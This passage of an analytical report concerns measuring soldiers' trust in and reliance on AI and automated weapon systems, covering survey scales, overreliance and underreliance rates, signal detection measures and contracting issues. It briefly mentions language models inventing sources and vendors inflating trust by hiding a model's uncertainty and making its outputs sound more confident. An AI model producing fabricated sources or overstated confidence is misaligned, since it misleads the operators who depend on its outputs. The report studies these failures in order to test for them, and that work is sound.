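A tester's conclusion can depend on whether the tester reports one combined score or separate scores for trust and distrust. Suppose an operator gives 6 out of 7 to all seven positive statements and 1 to the statements that the system is deceptive and underhanded. She gives 7 to the other three negative statements, about being wary, being suspicious of its outputs and expecting harmful outcomes, because she knows that the system sometimes misidentifies aircraft. Once the negative items are reverse-scored, her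 average is 4.9. A lukewarm colleague who gives 5 to every positive statement and 3 to every negative one averages 5.0. The combined scores are nearly the same, although the first operator is much closer to what the Army needed in its Patriot crews. Separate scores would show the difference, with the first operator at 6.0 for trust and 4.6 for distrust, and the second at 5.0 and 3.0.

The two factors may partly be a product of the questionnaire's wording. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, but they caution that people may answer negatively worded statements differently just because of the negative wording.

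The scale has other faults. In the Army data, "I am familiar with the system" fits poorly with the other statements, and the two factors account for less than half of the variation in the answers to it. This is unsurprising, since getting to know a system can lower trust as easily as raise it. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. A positive skew is more dangerous than a negative one for a buyer who wants to know whether operators trust a weapon too much or too little, because a high average may come partly from the questionnaire itself.

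Researchers also change the scale to suit their experiments. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"*, a 2025 review, warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undermine it. A test team that drops the statements about deception because its operators find them silly can no longer assume that the earlier validation applies.

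### Schaefer's scale for robots

Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI is longer and more concrete. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, "malfunction", "protect people" or "perform exactly as instructed", and their answers combine into a trust score between 0 and 100 per cent. The full version has 40 items and the short version 14. Schaefer started with 172 candidate items, and experts on the subject helped cut the list. The scale was developed over six experiments, two of which tested the finished scale.

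Several of the items suit military systems better than anything in the Jian scale. One is whether the robot will know the difference between friend and foe, which Patriot got wrong. Percentages also have an advantage over ratings from 1 to 7, because a tester can compare some of them with the robot's actual performance. If operators expect a robot to malfunction 5 per cent of the time and it malfunctions 20 per cent of the time, they are too optimistic.

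The overall score loses this advantage because it mixes items that a tester could check with others, such as "friendly", "lifelike" and "a good teammate", that have no true percentage. A crew asked how often their radar is friendly can only guess what the question means, and their answer still counts towards the total.

In *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), the HRI Scale Database's reviewers gave the scale a rating of 31 per cent, based on Schaefer's 2016 book chapter. The chapter reports a validity test but no definition of trust, factor analysis or measure of reliability, and the reviewers could find only 11 of the 14 short-form items in it. The rating covers only what the chapter reports, so it does not show that the scale is bad. But a defence tester who wanted to use the scale would have to consult the earlier research or redo some of the checks.

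### TOAST

TOAST, the short questionnaire in the Pentagon's repository of survey scales, is the main survey that defence researchers built for defence testers. Its developers at the Institute for Defense Analyses thought older scales annoyed operators and produced poor data by treating simple machines as if they had intentions. TOAST therefore has no statements about deceit or integrity. Four of its nine items are about understanding (for example, "I understand the system's limitations"). The other five are about performance (for example, "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds").

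Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested TOAST on one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both, the answers fell into the two intended factors. Scores on each factor also predicted scores on related concepts, which the researchers took as evidence of criterion validity, meaning that a scale agrees with outside measures it should agree with. Those measures were also self-reports, so the result does not show that TOAST predicts what people do.

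The understanding items are useful in principle, because an operator who knows a system's limits can better decide when to rely on it. But the items record only how well people think they understand the system. Someone who misunderstands how Patriot classifies tracks could sincerely give the top mark to "I understand how the system executes tasks". A short quiz on the system's limitations would expose the mistake.

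### Do survey scores predict reliance?

Porter and Fealing tested TOAST this way, in a task where people's choices could lose them points and sometimes money. They recruited 419 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed the results of the 294 who finished and met the requirements. Participants sorted pictures of live cartridges and empty casings. They could do it themselves or leave it to an automated assistant called Helper, which was right 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 60 per cent for the rest.

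In the first phase, participants decided for each picture whether to let Helper sort it. In the second, they decided for four pictures at a time, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 to 100 points. They filled in TOAST before training and after each phase.

The scores partly followed Helper's performance. After the first phase, they had fallen among people with the poor Helper but had not changed significantly among people with the good one. People with the poor Helper also did more of the sorting themselves, which was consistent with the fall in their scores. In the second phase, scores fell by a similar amount in both groups, even though neither Helper had become less accurate. The researchers suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each picture.

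Individual participants' final TOAST scores did not predict their reliance as the researchers measured it, with a correlation of −0.03. With 294 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.08, so even a moderate relationship between the two measures is unlikely.

Their measure of reliance is weak. They correlated TOAST with a slope, which describes how much more often a person chose to sort by hand as the penalty rose, rather than with how often each person used Helper. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The slope measures sensitivity to risk, and there is no strong reason to expect a trust score to predict that. Porter and Fealing offer the random order of the penalties as another explanation, since two people who lost faith in Helper at the same moment could have had very different sums at stake.

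The stakes were also low. Participants earned one dollar, plus a bonus of up to another dollar, and were not military operators who had trained on the system. The result is a good reason not to assume that TOAST scores predict reliance, but it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Porter and Fealing nevertheless conclude that widespread use of TOAST would help researchers predict whether users will accept new systems, which their own data do not support.

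McGrath and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested the Jian scale on AI in 2023. In each of their first two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about one of three AI applications, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans. Half read about a trustworthy version and half about an untrustworthy one. Participants rated their trust and then said whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in those intentions. In the second study, models without the scores explained between 30 and 55 per cent.

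These figures describe the relationship between trust ratings and intentions, so they are not directly comparable with the much weaker correlation of −0.03. The participants never used a system. They rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, about one story, on similar seven-point scales, and people tend to keep such answers consistent. "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are also close in meaning. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions, and they call for studies of actual behaviour.

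Some surveys measure intentions. On the Reliance Intentions Scale, people rate how willing they would be to depend on a system, rather than how good they think it is. In this report's terms, this willingness falls between trust and reliance. It may be closer to reliance than a general trust score is, but people are still predicting their own behaviour, usually in calmer conditions than those they will have to act in.

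Researchers sometimes validate other surveys against such intentions. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) used them, among other measures, to validate a questionnaire about whether people expect automation to be perfect. This is cheap and quick, but questionnaires can then be validated mainly against one another. A missile crew might score consistently on all of them and still fail to stop a bad engagement.

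### Do older surveys hold for current AI?

The Jian scale dates from a time when automation mostly meant autopilots and control systems. McGrath and colleagues provide the best evidence that it still works. In their first study, people who read about a high-performing system gave it much higher scores than people who read about a poor one. The difference was 1.6 standard deviations for a self-driving car and 1.9 for both a virtual assistant and a medical diagnosis app. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) If the scores follow a normal distribution, a difference of 1.6 means that a randomly chosen person who read about the high-performing system would give a higher score than one who read about the poor system about 87 per cent of the time.

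The scale was just as sensitive in the second study, which varied the system's integrity, for example whether it served the user's interests. The researchers also expected people who readily trust machines to give higher scores, and they mostly did. This agreement with a related concept is called convergent validity. Readiness to trust other people made little difference, so trust in AI may not simply be an extension of trust in humans.

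Reliability was also high. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, was 0.94 in both studies. It approaches 1 when people answer all the questions in a scale consistently. Alpha only measures consistency within one sitting, so a high value doesn't show that the same crew would give the same answers a week later if nothing had changed.

McGrath and colleagues then cut the scale to three statements, about whether the user has confidence in the AI assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, this short form detected differences in performance and integrity and predicted intentions about as well as the full version. Its alpha was 0.97, but a high alpha is expected when the statements are nearly synonymous. The short form is still clearly better than a question made up for the occasion if a tester wants to ask operators several times during an exercise.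 However, it omits the distrust statements, so it can't identify an operator who is both confident and wary.

The stories contrasted clearly good systems with clearly bad ones, but real products rarely differ so clearly. None of the four studies had people work with a language model, whose quality varies within a single session. A model may summarise a report well and then invent a source, so "The system is reliable" could get a different answer for each task. Some of the old wording fits better now, though. "The system is deceptive" was a strange item to ask about an autopilot, but it is reasonable for software that writes persuasive prose.

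Other researchers think the underlying idea of trust is out of date. Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, argue that older work assumed a human supervising a machine in one setting, with trust running only one way. They are developing a survey for systems that work with people more as partners. If they are right, an older scale could still measure trust in a missile battery that one crew supervises but miss much of what matters when a commander and an AI planning tool revise a plan together.

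### Where surveys are good enough

Surveys are good enough for comparing versions of a system. If similar crews use two versions under the same conditions and report much lower trust in one, testers have reason to investigate, even if they cannot predict what any individual operator will do. Both the Jian scale and TOAST have detected such differences. Smaller differences take more people to detect. About eight people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, but a difference of half a standard deviation, which is more plausible for a software update, would take about 64 per group. Many military tests do not have that many operators.

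They are also useful for tracking the same people's trust over time, as long as the wording and timing stay the same. A sudden fall in trust after an exercise can lead testers to a failure missing from the logs. A steady rise in trust while the system's error rate stays the same would be an early sign of complacency, which nobody could have noticed in Patriot crews before 2003.

Multi-factor surveys can help explain a problem that testers have already found. If operators keep overriding a system that works well, low scores for understanding suggest a problem with the training or the display, and low scores for performance suggest that they have seen the system fail or heard that it does. Testers would still need to interview the operators to find the specific cause.

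In all these uses, testers compare one score with another from the same survey. A single score is much harder to interpret. In Porter and Fealing's charts, for example, average TOAST scores were above the midpoint of the scale in every group, including the people whose Helper was wrong 40 per cent of the time.

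## How can a test tell whether trust is calibrated?

A test can show whether trust is calibrated by comparing what operators do when the system is right with what they do when it is wrong, in each of the conditions they will meet. The human-systems integration framework from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, uses a simpler rule that treats trust as calibrated when reliance matches the system's performance. A tester can check this by comparing how often operators accept the system's advice with how often the advice is right, but the two rates can match even when operators accept most of the system's mistakes.

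### Matching reliance to performance

A fictional aid labels vehicles in drone footage as hostile or not hostile. It is right in 90 per cent of cases in open terrain and 60 per cent in forest. Operators accept 85 per cent of its advice in both. In a test with equal numbers of open and forest cases, the aid is right 75 per cent of the time, so the operators' acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high.

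Operators undertrust the aid in open terrain, where they accept its output 5 points too little, and overtrust it in forest, where they accept it 25 points too much. A programme manager who saw only the pooled figure, which looks like mild overtrust, might tell them to be more careful. That could make them accept even less in the open, where the aid is good. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of cases. If five cases in six came from open terrain, the aid would be right 85 per cent of the time overall, and the same operators would appear perfectly calibrated.

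Calculating the gap separately for each condition fixes this, but matching rates can still mislead within a single condition. Suppose the operators learn about the forest problem and cut their acceptance there to 60 per cent. In 100 forest cases, the aid is right in 60 and wrong in 40. If the operators accept 60 answers at random, they accept on average 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A second crew might accept exactly the 60 right answers, and a third might accept all 40 wrong ones and only 20 right ones. All three crews satisfy the framework's rule because their acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy.

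### Overreliance and underreliance

A tester can tell these crews apart by sorting the cases according to whether the advice was right and whether the operators accepted it. The first crew's results look like this:

| | Operators accept | Operators reject |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (60 cases) | 36 | 24 |
| Advice is wrong (40 cases) | 24 | 16 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that operators accept, here 24 of 40, or 60 per cent. The underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject, here 24 of 60, or 40 per cent. If the tester instead divided the 24 accepted mistakes by all 100 cases, the result would fall whenever engineers made the aid more accurate, even if operators were no better at catching the mistakes that remained.

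*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, uses the same conditional measures. It calls accepting wrong advice "detrimental adherence" and rejecting right advice "detrimental override". A tester needs both rates, because a crew can show no underreliance by accepting all advice, or no overreliance by ignoring it. Yet past research has often measured the two separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and some studies measure only whether a person does better with the AI than alone.

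Matching is also a poor policy for an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad. In 100 open-terrain cases, an operator who always accepts the aid's advice gets 90 right. One who accepts 90 answers at random accepts 81 of the right ones and rejects one of the ten wrong ones. That makes 82 correct decisions, if rejecting wrong advice counts as correct. (It does here because the aid has only two labels. If there were ten types of vehicle, an operator who rejected a wrong label would still have to find the right one.)

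If the aid is right with probability *p* and the operator accepts a share *a* of its advice at random, the share of correct decisions is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). If *p* is above one half, the operator gets the most decisions right by accepting all the advice. The framework's rule would penalise her for overtrust, although she gets more cases right than an operator whose acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy.

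Matching suits beliefs, such as the percentage estimates in Schaefer's scale. But how operators should act on a correct belief also depends on what they can see for themselves and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Discrimination, caution and cost

Signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments tell a signal from noise, can separate these things. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice by treating correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of correct advice that people accept, which equals 100 per cent minus the underreliance rate. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong advice that they accept, which is the overreliance rate.

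Two numbers come out of these rates:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. The first number, *d′*, measures how well someone tells good advice from bad, and is zero for the crew that accepted forest advice at random. The second, *c*, measures caution, and is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for those who tend to reject it.

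Suppose one forest operator accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, while another accepts 30 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Both have a *d′* of 1.28, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But *c* is −0.64 for the first and +0.64 for the second, so the second operator requires much more evidence before accepting an answer.

The first operator makes 26 mistakes and the second 34, so the first is better if all mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the weighted totals are 106 and 50, and the second, more cautious operator is far better. The two are equal when accepting wrong advice is one and a half times as harmful. A tester cannot work out these weights from the test data, so someone with authority over the mission has to set them. The weights may change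 with the situation, because rejecting correct warnings can be disastrous in a saturation attack, for example.

Setting the loss from each kind of error determines the best level of caution. An operator should accept advice when the odds that it is right exceed the loss from accepting wrong advice divided by the loss from rejecting right advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same principle, defining the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff.

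The vehicle aid's chance of being right depends on which label it gives, and so does the harm from accepting a wrong one. Accepting a wrong "hostile" label can kill friendly soldiers, and accepting a wrong "not hostile" label can let an attacker through. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vehicles in open terrain are hostile and that the aid labels 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It will label 90 hostile vehicles and 90 harmless ones "hostile", so its "hostile" labels are right only half the time. Its "not hostile" labels are right in 810 of 820 cases, or about 99 per cent. Operators who accept 90 per cent of each label match the aid's overall accuracy but rely far too much on the "hostile" label, which leads to shooting.

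Testers should therefore report overreliance and underreliance separately for each label. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) supports this with a model in which an operator does best by applying one criterion when the system raises an alert and another when it does not.

The formula for *d′* breaks down when a crew accepts all or none of the advice of one kind, because *z* is then infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count of acceptances and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same correction to measure whether people can recognise AI teammates. If a crew rejects all three wrong answers in a short test, the correction raises its overreliance rate from zero to 12.5 per cent. Testers should publish the raw counts beside *d′* so that readers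 can see how much the correction affects the score.

### Did the advice change the decision?

None of these rates shows whether the advice changed the operator's decisions. Suppose the aid gives ten wrong answers and an operator accepts four of them, which is an overreliance rate of 40 per cent. If she wrote down her own judgement first, the tester might find that she had already made the same mistake in three of those four cases. In the other seven cases she was right at first, and the aid misled her once, a rate of 14 per cent. All four errors affect the mission, but three call for better training in recognising vehicles and only one is a problem of reliance.

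Much recent research records this first judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used the older approach, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten used a newer approach, published in 2023, which has two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. The remaining two classified all eight combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

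The newer measures identify the cause of an error better, but they leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. In a weapon system, those may be the most dangerous cases. If operators get most of their information from the system's display, as the Patriot crews did, they may have no independent judgement to abandon. A military test would need the older measures to count bad outcomes and the newer ones to help explain them.

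Raees and Papangelis found little agreement on which measures to use, and the terms also conflict. When a person starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer, this counts as appropriate reliance under the older approach, correct AI reliance under the newer one, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Two contractors using different definitions could therefore report different amounts of overreliance from the same log. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their typical values may be a poor guide for trained crews.

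### What the experiments found

People are not very good at telling right AI advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI was right and a person's first judgement was wrong, the person adopted the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person's first judgement was right, the person kept their own answer in 80 per cent of cases.

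These people would score well on a test that measured only overreliance, because they rejected four out of five wrong answers. But they also rejected about two out of three right answers. The averages imply a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly 0.6, which means they were weak at telling right answers from wrong ones and had a strong tendency to reject advice.

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for what such habits cost. If the operator alone is right with probability *q* and the aid with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently, the team's accuracy is

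*qp* + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*pH*

The first term covers cases where the operator and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the operator is right and rejects the AI's wrong advice, and the third covers cases where the operator is wrong and accepts the AI's correct advice. *H* and *F* apply only when the two disagree, because the formula assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

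Suppose the fictional vehicle operators are right 70 per cent of the time unaided and respond to advice as the people in these datasets did. In open terrain, the team would be right about 78 per cent of the time, better than the operators alone but well short of the aid's 90 per cent. In forest, the team would be right 70.5 per cent of the time, so the aid would add almost nothing.

Berger and colleagues tried another arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person settles disagreements. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time. The arrangement was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and every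 error counted equally. A buyer who cares most about wrong "hostile" labels might prefer ordinary advice, despite its lower overall accuracy.

Giving people more information about the AI has had mixed results. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of people getting better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones when it explained them. In theory, more information should help if it signals when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

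For example, an aid might be right in 85 of 100 cases but mark 20 cases as doubtful, including 14 of its 15 errors. An operator who accepts the other 80 answers and judges the doubtful cases herself, at 70 per cent accuracy, gets 93 right. She would get 90 right by accepting every answer from an aid that is 90 per cent accurate but doesn't mark doubtful cases. The improvement depends on people using the marks, however, and Raees and Papangelis list displays of the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results from second opinions and from making people think about a case before they accept the advice.

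### Is there a minimum performance for trust?

Razin and Alexander tell testers that users will not initially be able to trust a system that performs below a threshold of 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. If that were true, testing would be simpler, because a programme could treat the threshold as a minimum requirement and worry less about overtrust in conditions where the system falls below it, such as the forest in the example of the fictional aid.

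The 2004 review cited for the claim does not support it in that form. It describes evidence that existing trust falls quickly once reliability drops below some level, with estimates of 90, 70 and 60 per cent. The review says this level depends heavily on the system and context, and concludes that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse. Predictability can matter as much as the size of a fault, since small unpredictable faults reduced trust more than large constant ones. The closest support for a threshold at the start is a finding that early unreliability keeps trust and reliance low even after the system improves, which is a reason not to introduce a system too early.

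*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* (2007) gives a similar figure for how reliable automation must be to be worth using. It says that people may do better to ignore automation that is less than about 75 per cent reliable, but that they may keep depending on it anyway.

People don't necessarily rely on a high-performing aid either. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a *d′* of 3, which means it was right about 93 per cent of the time if it made both kinds of error equally often. They underused it so much that their results were close to those of the least efficient models the researchers chose for comparison. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

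So the 70 to 85 per cent range should not be an acceptance threshold for trust, and a tester should look for overtrust in the forest because the aid performs poorly there.

### Knowing the right answer

All these calculations depend on ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answer in each case. On a test range, testers can place the vehicles and know which ones represent the enemy. In combat, they often learn the truth about only some decisions. Because the Tornado was shot down, investigators could establish that it was friendly. But if a crew ignores an alert and the track disappears, nobody may ever know whether the alert was right. Operational records can therefore miss many cases in which crews rejected the system's advice, making underreliance very hard to estimate.

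Testers also need to know how reliable the system is in each condition, based on cases that represent how it will be used. If they insert extra wrong answers to see whether operators catch them, they can still measure overreliance, but they have to estimate the system's normal reliability from other data. Operators also have to be able to recognise the conditions. Knowing that the system fails in forest helps them, but knowing that it fails on images with an unusual pixel pattern helps only if the display warns them.

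For some tasks, experts have to supply the ground truth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* scores people's final decisions against expert judgement, which is reasonable as long as the experts agree. A planning tool that recommends one of several defensible routes is harder to assess, because a tester cannot calculate overreliance until someone decides which recommendations were wrong.

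## Why do research measures fail to carry over to acquisition tests?

Researchers built most trust measures to compare groups of volunteers, but an acquisition test has to assess one system with a handful of soldiers and produce a result that a buyer can hold a contractor to. Military testers also have little practice at this kind of measurement. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the equipment's performance and reliability and neglected how equipment and operators work together.

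### Soldiers, civilians and danger

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that existing trust scales do not suit weapons. They work at the US Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, where they were assigned to develop trust measures for armed autonomous systems. They object that the data behind the scales come mainly from civilians, or from young military personnel with little soldiering experience. They also think the questions are worded too generally to capture what is particular to trusting a weapon in battle.

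Their description fits most samples in the studies of the Jian scale and TOAST, although one of TOAST's first two samples had military ties.

The difference between students and soldiers matters if they interpret the questions differently. "The system is reliable" could mean "it is usually right" to a student and "it still works after a night in the rain" to an infantryman. The same score would then reflect two different beliefs, and a pass mark based on students' scores would mislead a tester. Danger may also change how people act on the same belief. Participants in Porter and Fealing's cartridge task lost points for mistakes. In a missile battery, a crew can die if it rejects a correct warning, or kill a friendly pilot if it accepts a wrong one.

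But Mezzacappa and colleagues do not show that a civilian scale gives wrong results with soldiers. They say only that "one could argue" that the stress of battle makes questions of trust more acute. Some evidence suggests otherwise. The Jian scale split into trust and distrust among students in 2008 and again in the Army's target-identification studies, so at least its structure stayed the same when the tasks became more military. Writing new questions for soldiers does not guarantee a better scale. Mezzacappa and colleagues concede that an early version of their own questionnaire may not measure trust clearly.

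Testers could settle much of the question at an affordable price by giving one scale to experienced soldiers and to civilians who work with the same system. They would check whether the answers group in the same way and whether the scores predict reliance equally well. But testers cannot reproduce mortal danger, because soldiers who fire training rounds at a practice target know that nobody is shooting back. Fear could make a crew rely on the system more or override it more, so testers cannot tell whether a calm test overstates or understates reliance. Tests of marksmanship and fatigue have the same limit, and armies still use the evidence they can get when they buy rifles.

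### When operators have no choice

An operator relies on a system only if she could choose not to use it, and test plans usually remove that choice because testers need to find out whether the system works. A crew that leaves it switched off for half the exercise produces half the data. In one of the Army's live-fire events, for example, the scenarios required soldiers to use an armed drone to drop training rounds on targets, whatever they thought of it. A log of how often each soldier used the drone would show full reliance for confident and sceptical soldiers alike.

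An operator who is ordered to use a targeting aid may still decide whether to accept each label and whether to check it first, and testers can count those decisions. Testers get less information from a system that acts by itself, as Patriot does in automatic mode, because the operator can only choose how closely to watch and when to step in. A crew that never steps in may trust the system too much, may have stopped paying attention, or may have had no reason to intervene. To tell these apart, testers need cases in which the crew should have intervened.

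Compulsory use can be the realistic test condition. If a battalion is going to order its crews to keep the system on, a test that lets them turn it off measures how they use an option they will not have in service.

If crews will have discretion in the field, planners can give them some in the test. The human-systems framework from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, recommends setting aside resources for free-play testing, in which participants act as they see fit rather than follow a script. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, which summarises the framework, the aim is to bring out unexpected behaviour by people or machines. These tests would also show when crews choose to use the system.

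Suppose a programme has twelve missions and makes four of them free play. If crews leave the system off in three of those four, the programme learns something important about trust but has only nine missions from which to judge the system's performance. A manager with a fixed budget may see only that a quarter of the performance data is missing.

### Too few soldiers

A system with an AI component needs more testing than a conventional one. The guidebook warns that its behaviour can change so abruptly with the environment that testers may have to place test points closer together and across a wider range than in the usual statistical designs. But few soldiers are available for testing. Most of the events that Mezzacappa and colleagues describe had between ten and 26 soldiers, and the live-fire trial of the drone had 18.

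Suppose a programme requires at least 70 per cent of operators to rely on a system appropriately, and 14 of the 18 soldiers it tests do. That is 78 per cent, but the sample is too small to show whether the system meets the requirement. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated using Wilson's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 55 to 91 per cent. The share of all soldiers who would rely on the system inappropriately could plausibly be nearly half, or less than one in ten.

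With 18 soldiers, the confidence interval lies entirely above 70 per cent only if at least 17 succeed, and entirely below it only if eight or fewer do. Any result from nine to 16 doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 70 per cent. A ministry that required 17 successes would reject many good systems. If 85 per cent of all operators would rely on a system appropriately, a random sample of 18 would include at least 17 such operators only about 22 per cent of the time. If the observed success rate stayed at 78 per cent, the programme would need about 135 soldiers to confirm that the true rate exceeds 70 per cent.

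Testers can get more out of a small group by counting decisions. If each of the 18 soldiers makes 40 decisions, the test yields 720. These are not 720 independent pieces of evidence, though, because a soldier who accepts one wrong answer is more likely than others to accept the next. Statisticians allow for this with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = *nm* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

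Here *n* is the number of soldiers, *m* is the number of decisions each makes, and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same soldier. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 720 decisions carry about as much information as 82 independent ones. With the same 78 per cent success rate, the interval narrows considerably, to about 68 to 85 per cent, but still includes 70. Longer sessions would not help much, since even an unlimited number of decisions by 18 soldiers would carry only as much information as 90 independent ones.

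Testing in many conditions increases these numbers further. Five factors, such as terrain, light, weather, altitude and jamming, with three settings each, make 243 combinations. Testers may be able to run the model alone through all of them overnight, but a soldier who spent two minutes on each of ten cases per combination would need 81 hours.

It makes sense to use the automated runs to decide how to use the soldiers' time. The guidebook describes ways to search for situations in which a model performs unreliably, and testers could put crews into a few of those. The results would show how crews cope with the model at its worst, not how they perform on average. The tests could also miss problems that arise where the model performs well, such as an operator who has stopped checking because nothing ever goes wrong.

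### Results that expire

A trust result describes one crew's view of one version of a system at one time. Trust can change even when the system does not, as TOAST scores did in the second phase of Porter and Fealing's experiment.

The system usually changes too. Speakers told the National Academies committee that performance could shift significantly with every update to a fielded model. The committee says that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. But developers may retrain them, and must then do regression testing, repeating earlier tests to check that the new version can still do what the old one did. According to the guidebook, a revised model may also need to be validated and accredited again. Programmes will therefore have to keep test teams and facilities that they would normally close or cut back after fielding.

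Testers can repeat a software regression test exactly, but not a test that involves people, because returning soldiers already know the scenarios and have months of experience with the old version. If testers recruit new soldiers instead, a change in the score might come from the update or from the different group of soldiers.

An update can also upset a crew's calibration even if it makes the model more accurate. Say the old version mislabelled ten of 100 vehicles, and the crew had learned to spot all ten mistakes. The new version mislabels only six vehicles, two of the old ten and four that the old version labelled correctly. If the crew keep their old habits, they will catch the two but accept the four, whereas they accepted none of the old version's mistakes. They will also doubt eight labels that are now correct. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent, so a regression test that measured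 only accuracy would pass the update.

Retesting crews after every update would be impossible for software that changes monthly, and it is probably unnecessary. Testers could run both versions on the same stored cases and count those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The earlier trust result could stand for now if there were no such cases, but crews would have to return for testing if there were many or if they involved labels that lead to shooting. The guidebook already recommends performance thresholds that trigger intervention after fielding, and a count of new errors could be one of them. Setting that threshold would take experiments that run for more than one session and measure how quickly crews notice that a familiar system has begun to fail in new ways.

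### What a contractor can answer for

Researchers usually ask what makes trust rise or fall. An experiment might show that explanations increase the share of soldiers who rely on a system appropriately from 62 to 68 per cent, and that the difference is unlikely to be chance. A designer can use that finding, but a buyer also needs to know whether 68 per cent is enough. More experiments of the same kind cannot settle that, because the answer depends on how much harm the ministry will tolerate from the other 32 per cent.

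The armed services settle such questions for conventional equipment with key performance parameters. The National Academies committee doubted that fixed parameters always suit AI. It wanted sponsors to write specifications that are neither too broad nor too restrictive. It also warned that a service could discard an AI system for missing a narrowly written requirement, even if the system performed better than expected in tests.

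The committee recommended that the Air Force link AI tools to existing requirements where possible. Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to drone video, had done this. Its staff searched the requirements databases for units that had asked for help processing such footage, and matched commercial algorithms to those requests.

This gets software to units sooner, but it does little for trust. An old request for help with drone video is unlikely to specify how often analysts should catch the software's mistakes. The committee's warning about narrow requirements also applies to trust scores. A programme that wrote "70 per cent" into a contract today would be enforcing a number that very little evidence supports.

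A contractor will also want to know what it is responsible for. It controls the model and the display, while the ministry chooses the crews, trains them and writes their procedures. If an army cuts a training course from ten days to three, and its crews then accept too many wrong answers, the contractor can fairly reply that its software met the specification. Once payment depends on the score, Hawley's complaint about poorly prepared test crews will become a matter for legal dispute.

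A contract can deal with part of this by requiring the company to supply the training course along with the system. Government testers would then give the course to soldiers the company had not picked, and the company would be responsible for the results. For some results, the ministry could also restrict the system's use instead of failing it, which is easier to defend than applying a single pass mark. For example, if crews rely on a targeting aid appropriately in open country but not in forest, the ministry could approve it for open country only and ask for a better display.

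### Paying for a higher score

If a contract rewards high trust, the vendor gains by raising trust whether or not the system deserves it. Instead of improving the model, the vendor could spend less by hiding the model's uncertainty, making its outputs sound more confident, or scheduling the survey after a smooth demonstration.

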